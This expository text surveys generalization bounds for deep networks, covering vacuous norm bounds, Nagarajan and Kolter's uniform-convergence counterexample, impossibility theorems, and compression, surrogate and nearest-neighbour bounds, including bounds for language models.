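An error rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so a bound above that is vacuous. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on subsets of FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. With 100 training images, the path norm was about 100,000, or about 10,000 after dividing by the margin. Path-norm bounds also divide by the square root of the number of training images, here 10, which leaves about 1,000. Before constants and logarithms are included, the bound on the error rate is therefore about 100,000 percent.

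For language models, the natural threshold for a useful bound is the loss from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary, which is 15.62 bits per token for GPT-2 Small. One of the bounds in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) is 20.11 bits, although the measured loss is 7.37.

Loose bounds could still be informative. If a bound were always a thousand times too large, it would still rank networks correctly and show which changes reduce the gap. Many researchers defend their bounds this way, so others have tested whether the bounds rise and fall with the gap.

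### Bounds that grow with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained networks with five layers of 1,024 neurons on MNIST. They used stochastic gradient descent, computing each step from a single example, and stopped when the network classified 99 percent of the images correctly with a margin of at least 10.

As the number of training images n grew, the test error fell like n^(−0.43). But the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, and the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least like n^0.4. As a result, the norm-based bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least like n^0.68. Ten times as many images cut the error by a factor of 2.7 but raised the bounds almost fivefold. Bounds that count weights are also vacuous here, but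 they shrink like 1/√n. The norm-based bounds behaved better when each training step used more examples.

### Comparisons across thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, varying seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and the optimiser. For each pair of networks, they checked whether the one with the larger measure also had the larger generalisation gap. A measure's score is the share of pairs it orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. Scores run from −1 to 1, and random guessing scores 0.

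A measure can score well just by reflecting depth, because depth affects the gap. One that reflected only depth and was otherwise random would score 0.36. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the scores over all seven settings. Under this method, the depth measure scores only 0.11.

Many norm-based measures did worse than guessing. The bound based on the product of spectral norms had a strong negative correlation with the generalization gap. Sharpness measures, which record how much the loss rises when one perturbs the weights, did best overall. They include several PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to networks with randomly perturbed weights. Gradient noise and training speed also had some predictive value.

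Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging because it hides consistent failures. A theory that is right about most changes but always wrong about depth does not explain depth, even if its average score is good. They compared 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of experiments and scored each measure by its worst case. Every measure predicted the wrong direction every time for at least one change of setting.

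The measures' accuracy depended on what was varied. Most correctly predicted the effect of more training data, and norm-based measures did better than the others when only the learning rate changed. The effects of width and depth were hard to predict with any measure, although some PAC-Bayes measures predicted them correctly in a large fraction of the cases.

Dziugaite and colleagues use a linear classifier to illustrate how a correct bound on error can fail to explain why the error is low. If the classifier separates the data with a large margin, a valid bound on its error is proportional to the length of its weight vector. But this length, like other plain weight norms, can change without affecting the predictions. It reflects how the data and the learning method interacted, and does not cause the low error.

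### Measures that change when predictions do not

In Zhang and Louis's FashionMNIST experiment, the path norm differed greatly between three optimiser settings, while the test error hardly differed. Under stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the path norm fell steadily with more data. Under Adam, another common optimiser, with the same learning rate, it was about 0.1 instead of 100,000, and it both rose and fell. When Adam's learning rate was reduced tenfold, the path norm started above 100,000 and fell by four orders of magnitude. The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted all its training data.

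They also prove that some changes of this kind leave the predictions unchanged. In many modern networks, normalisation layers cancel the overall scale of the weights. Training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay then gives the same predictor at every step as training with an exponentially growing learning rate and suitably adjusted decay. The growing learning rate makes the weights much larger, so any measure that depends on their raw size can take very different values for the same function.

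One PAC-Bayes measure was much more stable, but its values were almost the same for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the test errors differed widely. A bound based on the probability that randomly drawn weights fit the training data did reflect these differences. Zhang and Louis calculate this bound by approximating the network with a Gaussian process, so it cannot account for any effect of the optimiser or of features learned in training.

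Some researchers regard a measure's sensitivity to the optimiser as an advantage, since the optimiser influences which function the network learns. Zhang and Louis accept this where the predictions change, but they object to measures that change by orders of magnitude when test error and predictions stay almost fixed.

### Nagarajan and Kolter's counterexample

A natural remedy is to restrict the hypothesis class to the functions that training produces, but Nagarajan and Kolter constructed an example in which even this cannot help. In their example, the learner is a linear classifier and each input has two parts.

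- The signal is 2y·u, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n.
- The noise consists of D independent, normally distributed coordinates with variance 32/D, so its squared length is close to 32.

The weights start at zero, and the learner takes one gradient step of size 1 for each example. The weights on the signal are then 2n·u, and the weights on the noise are the sum over all examples of yᵢ times the noise in example i. For n = 1,000 and D = 1 million, the classifier behaves as follows.

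1. On a new input, the signal contributes 4y to the output. The noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32·√(n/D), or about 1. The classifier errs only if this amount exceeds 4 in the wrong direction, which happens for about 4 inputs in 100,000.
2. On a training input, the noise matches its own copy in the weights and contributes about 32y more. The classifier is therefore right on all the training data.
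3. Now reverse the noise in every training input and keep the signals and labels. The output becomes about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier is wrong on every example in this reversed dataset.

The reversed dataset has the same distribution as the original because normal noise is symmetric. A uniform bound may exclude a small share δ of possible training sets, but it must hold for every remaining dataset and every function in the class. If δ is at most 1/4, then for at least half of all datasets, both the dataset and its reversed version remain. For such a pair, the class contains a classifier with a true error close to 0 and an error of 1 on one of the two datasets, so the bound must be almost 1.

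Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network trained in the usual way to tell which of two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, an input with 1,000 coordinates lay on. The network had 100,000 hidden neurons and was trained on between about 4,000 and 65,000 examples. Moving each training input to the other sphere and switching its label gave a dataset with the same distribution, and the network misclassified all of it, even though its test error fell roughly like 1/√n. They conjecture that training generally finds functions that are simple on a large scale but have tiny irregularities near the training inputs. Such irregularities rarely affect new data but make a uniform bound large.

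### What the theorem rules out

The theorem applies to every fixed class that contains the learner's outputs for at least a fraction 1 − δ of training sets, including the smallest such class, whose members all have tiny true error. It also applies to bounds that give each function its own value, as long as that value does not depend on the training set.

Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026) describe the result more broadly in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*. They say that every uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning, because such sets contain networks that memorise noise. The original theorem concerns particular learners and distributions, and its classes need not contain any function that does badly on new data.

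The theorem also applies only to two-sided bounds. In the counterexample the gap is large in the harmless direction, since the classifier does worse on the reversed training set than on new data. If every function in the class has a true error below ε, then E(f) − Eₙ(f) is also below ε. But proving that every function that training can output has a small true error is the original problem. Covers and Rademacher complexity bound the gap in both directions, so the theorem applies to them. Nagarajan and Kolter show that the same limit applies to PAC-Bayes bounds, which researchers usually state in one direction.

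Their result leaves open whether uniform bounds can work for training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), repeats this caveat. The result also does not contradict the classical theorem that learning a class under every distribution requires uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that one algorithm can still do well on one distribution for reasons other than uniform convergence.

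### No good estimate from the training set alone

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves impossibility results that apply beyond uniform bounds. For a class of VC dimension d and at most d/2 training examples, no formula can estimate the true error from the training set and the learned function for all learners and distributions.

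1. Take d inputs that the class shatters, all equally likely. At least half of them do not occur in the training set.
2. Suppose the learner returns a function h that fits the training data, and h happens to be the true function. Its error is 0.
3. Suppose instead that coin flips decide the labels of the unseen inputs. Another learner may return the same h from the same training set, and h is then wrong on about half of the unseen inputs, or at least a quarter of all inputs.
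4. The formula gives the same estimate in both cases, so in one of them it is off by at least about 1/8.

For any formula in this setting, there is a family in which such failures affect at least 49 percent of the combinations of learner and distribution.

A formula that may also depend on the learner can estimate error more reliably. For example, if a learner always returns the same function, its training error is already a good estimate of its error on new data. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that in a rich enough class, if a learner does well on some part of the class, no formula can reliably estimate its error across the whole class.

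The main example uses linear functions modulo a prime q. Any two different functions agree on exactly 1/q of all inputs, so the learned function's error is either 0 or 1 − 1/q, which is 0.91 for q = 11. When there are fewer examples than input coordinates and the learner favours some linear subspace of the functions, no formula estimates the error to within 0.45 with probability above 0.6, while choosing between 0 and 0.91 by a coin flip succeeds with probability 0.5.

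These theorems leave room for an accurate bound for a particular network on real images, but such a bound needs an assumption about the distribution or the learner, or more data. A separate validation set, for example, gives an accurate estimate, but Gastpar and colleagues regard it as a measurement that offers little insight into why the network does well.

### Replies in defence of uniform bounds

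Real data do not contain perfectly symmetric noise or labels that are linear functions modulo 11, which limits how much the counterexamples show about any particular network. But the network for the two spheres is an ordinary one with ordinary training, and Gastpar and colleagues note that their theorem on VC dimension also applies to a small set of natural images if one assumes nothing about the labels. They acknowledge that other researchers may not consider tightness in every case important, since one can check directly whether a bound is tight for a given network.

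Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, give a mathematical reply. They replace the learned function f̂ by a modified predictor Q and split the gap into three parts:

E(f̂) − Eₙ(f̂) = [E(f̂) − E(Q)] + [E(Q) − Eₙ(Q)] + [Eₙ(Q) − Eₙ(f̂)].

A uniform bound has to control only the middle part. This resembles rounding f̂ to a member of a cover, except that Q need not be close to f̂ on the training data.

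In one example, inputs are strings of 1,000 bits, and the label indicates whether at most half of the bits are 1. The learner returns a function that is wrong only on strings that were not in the training set but whose complements, with every bit reversed, were. This function almost never errs on new data, because a random string is very unlikely to be the complement of a training input. But it is always wrong on a training set made of those complements, so a uniform bound over the functions the learner can return is close to 1.

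Suppose we forget the first k bits of every training input and average the predictor over all ways of filling them in. The true error stays the same on average, and the training error rises only slightly. The error on the complements falls to about 2^(−k), because only one of the 2^k ways of filling in the bits recovers the original input. For 10,000 examples and k = 25, Negrea and colleagues' bound on the expected gap is about 0.016.

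Nagarajan and Kolter had anticipated part of this reply. In their linear example, deleting the weights on the noise leaves a classifier with few parameters and a good bound, but this does not fully explain why the original classifier works. Negrea and colleagues use uniform convergence for only part of the explanation, and agree that other methods must control the difference between f̂ and Q. For real networks, one would still have to find a suitable Q.

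### Covering only the weights that training visits

A training run visits only a tiny part of the space of all weights. Several groups, including those of Umut Simsekli, Benjamin Dupuis, Rayna Andreeva and Mario Tuci, therefore bound the generalization gap only for the weights that the run visits. Leroux and colleagues survey this work.

The simplest result uses the box-counting dimension q of a set of weights, which is the rate at which its metric entropy grows with log(1/ε). Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most K times the distance between two weight vectors. For a fixed set of weights and large enough n, every gap is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

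√( (2q·ln(nK²) + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

With n = 50,000, K = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.09 for q = 10 and 28 for q = 1 million. The number of weights does not appear in the bound, so it could be small for a very large network if training stayed on a low-dimensional set.

The union bound needs a list fixed in advance, but the visited set depends on the training data. The bounds must therefore include a further term for how strong that dependence is. Without this term, the argument could be applied to the final network alone, a set with one member and dimension zero, and would wrongly imply that its gap is always small.

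In Dupuis and colleagues' version, this term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the visited set and a prior over sets, fixed before seeing the data. With 50,000 examples, the term must stay below about 110 nats (160 bits) to contribute less than 0.1 to the bound. Leroux and colleagues call such information terms intractable for practical optimisers. Tuci and colleagues replace them with the assumption that training is stable, meaning that changing a few training examples changes the losses along the path only slightly. One must then establish this stability for the optimiser in question.

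The dimension itself is also a problem, because a real training run visits only finitely many points and any finite set has dimension zero. The dimension therefore describes an idealised continuous path. More recent measures are computed directly from the visited points. One of them uses the shortest network of straight lines between points that connects them all. It raises the length of each line to a power and adds the results, so the value is small when the points stay close together.

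### Complexity around the trained network

A cover assigns the same complexity to every function in a class. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, instead give each function its own. They fix a prior distribution π over the functions before seeing the data. The complexity of f at accuracy ε is ln(1/π(ball)), where the ball contains all functions within ε of f. With high probability, the gap of every f is at most a constant times

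ε + √( ln(1/π(ball)) / n ),

plus a small term that does not depend on f, and we may choose the best ε separately for each f.

This extends the argument with covers. If the prior π gives equal probability to the N(ε) members of a cover, every ball contains at least one of them, so the complexity is at most ln N(ε). The complexity is smaller for functions in a region where π puts much more probability. The distance in the definition depends on the training data, so a function's complexity can change with the training set, and Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem does not rule this out.

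For fully connected networks, Li and Xu simplify the bound, up to constants and logarithms, to

√( (1/n)·Σ (width before + width after)·(effective rank) ),

where the sum runs over the layers. The effective rank counts the directions in which the inputs to a layer vary noticeably across the data. With five layers of width 100 and 50,000 examples, the expression is 1.4 if the inputs use all 100 directions and 0.32 if they use only five. No product of layer norms appears.

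In Li and Xu's experiments, training reduced the effective ranks. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, most layers had an effective rank close to zero. Larger networks often had a lower total complexity, which matches the observation that they often do better on new data.

However, their unconditional theorem measures distances partly on the unknown distribution of new data, so one cannot calculate the bound from the training set alone. A second theorem uses only the training data, but it assumes that the important directions in the sample match those in the population closely enough. Li and Xu ask, as an open problem, when this assumption holds.

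### Short descriptions of the trained network

The bound for finite classes treats all k functions alike, but we can divide the permitted failure probability δ unequally. Fix a code before seeing the data, and let ℓ(f) be the length in bits of the code word for f. If no code word is the beginning of another, the numbers 2^(−ℓ(f)) add up to at most 1. Giving f the share δ·2^(−ℓ(f)) and applying Hoeffding's inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the code satisfies

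E(f) ≤ Eₙ(f) + √( (ℓ(f)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The code can include huge networks, as long as the network that training returns has a short description. With 50,000 examples, the last term is 0.1 for a description of about 1,400 bits and 0.5 for about 36,000 bits. A network with a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits, so it needs drastic compression.

Sanae Lotfi and colleagues achieved this in 2022 by letting the weights vary only within a random low-dimensional subspace and rounding the coordinates. In 2024 they extended the method to language models, as Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain recount in *Bound to Disagree* (2026). The extended method also requires the change to each weight matrix to have low rank. Because the usual loss is infinite when the model gives the correct token probability zero, Lotfi and colleagues mix a little of the uniform guess into every prediction.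 If the uniform guess has a weight of 10 percent, for example, the loss of a model with GPT-2's vocabulary is at most about 19 bits. To keep the generalisation gap below 5 bits, the model's description may then use only about 0.2 bits per independent training example.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* measures a model's complexity by the number of features it uses (on the order of 10,000) instead of its number of weights. Its results, in bits per token, are as follows:

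| Model | Calibration examples | Measured loss | Bound | Even guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

The best bound for GPT-2 Small guarantees that the model gives the correct token, on geometric average, at least about 1.7 times the probability that uniform guessing would. The measured loss corresponds to a factor of about 300. For Gemma-2B, the guaranteed factor is about 21 and the measured one is about 3,000. These bounds are no longer vacuous, but they account for only a small part of what the models can do.

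The method works better when the language model is fixed and one chooses only its instructions. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 312 bits. With 100 examples, the last term of the bound is about 1.05, so the bound is vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) improves such bounds with more informative priors, which give likely prompts shorter codes. At 3 bits per token, the last term would be 0.47. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the method to training in which an automatic check scores the model's answers.

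Zhang and Louis doubt that the tight compression bounds of 2022 explain why networks generalise. They found that most of the bound's value came from the compressed network's training error. This error was large and grew with n until it was close to the same network's test error. The complexity term hardly changed with n, and was about as flat for MNIST as for CIFAR-10. The guarantee also applies only to the compressed network, while the original may fit its training data perfectly.

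### Bounds through a surrogate or a representation

Bazinet and colleagues carry a guarantee for a simple network over to the original one. Let f be the network of interest and h a simpler surrogate with a good bound. Whenever f makes an error, either h makes an error too or the two disagree. Therefore

error rate of f ≤ error rate of h + rate of disagreement between f and h.

Disagreement does not depend on the correct labels, so one can estimate it on unlabelled data that neither network saw in training. The network f can have any architecture and number of weights.

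The surrogate can be a compressed network, a PAC-Bayes predictor, or a predictor that a learner can reconstruct from a few of its training examples. In the last case, the description is the list of those examples. If 500 out of 50,000 are enough, the bound adds about 0.17 to the surrogate's error rate on the other 49,500. Bazinet and colleagues apply the method to image classifiers and to two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, that classify product reviews. The method requires fresh unlabelled inputs from the same distribution, and its bound is useful only if some simple surrogate agrees with f on most of them.

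Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, use the network's last hidden layer instead of a separately trained surrogate. This layer turns each input into a vector, its representation. A nearest-neighbour rule then classifies a new input by a majority vote among the training examples with the closest representations. To certify a network, they divide the training data into five parts and train a further network on each set of four. The bound adds up three quantities, each with an allowance for chance:

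- the error rate of the nearest-neighbour rule on the part left out of training,
- how often the rule disagrees with the network trained on the other four parts,
- how often that network disagrees with the one trained on all the data, measured on separate unlabelled inputs.

For ResNet-50 trained from scratch, the bound on the error rate is 12.4 percent on CIFAR-10 and 44.6 percent on CIFAR-100. If the representation comes from a network trained on other data, the bound reduces to the error rate of the nearest-neighbour rule and is tighter. The following values are in percent.

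| Representation | Data | Error of the rule | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L, pretrained | CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| DINOv2-L, pretrained | CIFAR-100 | 10.4 | 12.1 |
| DINOv2-L, pretrained | ImageNet | 20.9 | 23.1 |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | CIFAR-10 | 18.0 | 20.1 |
| ResNet-18, random weights | CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 65.8 |

These bounds are tight because they rest on held-out data. The same held-out part would give a direct estimate of the error of the network trained on the other four parts, and the bound would usually be tighter without the nearest-neighbour rule. However, using the rule shows where errors arise. In the experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the error of the nearest-neighbour rule made up most of the bound. When Göring and colleagues prevented the network from placing images of the same category close together, it still fitted all its training data but no longer did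 well on new images.
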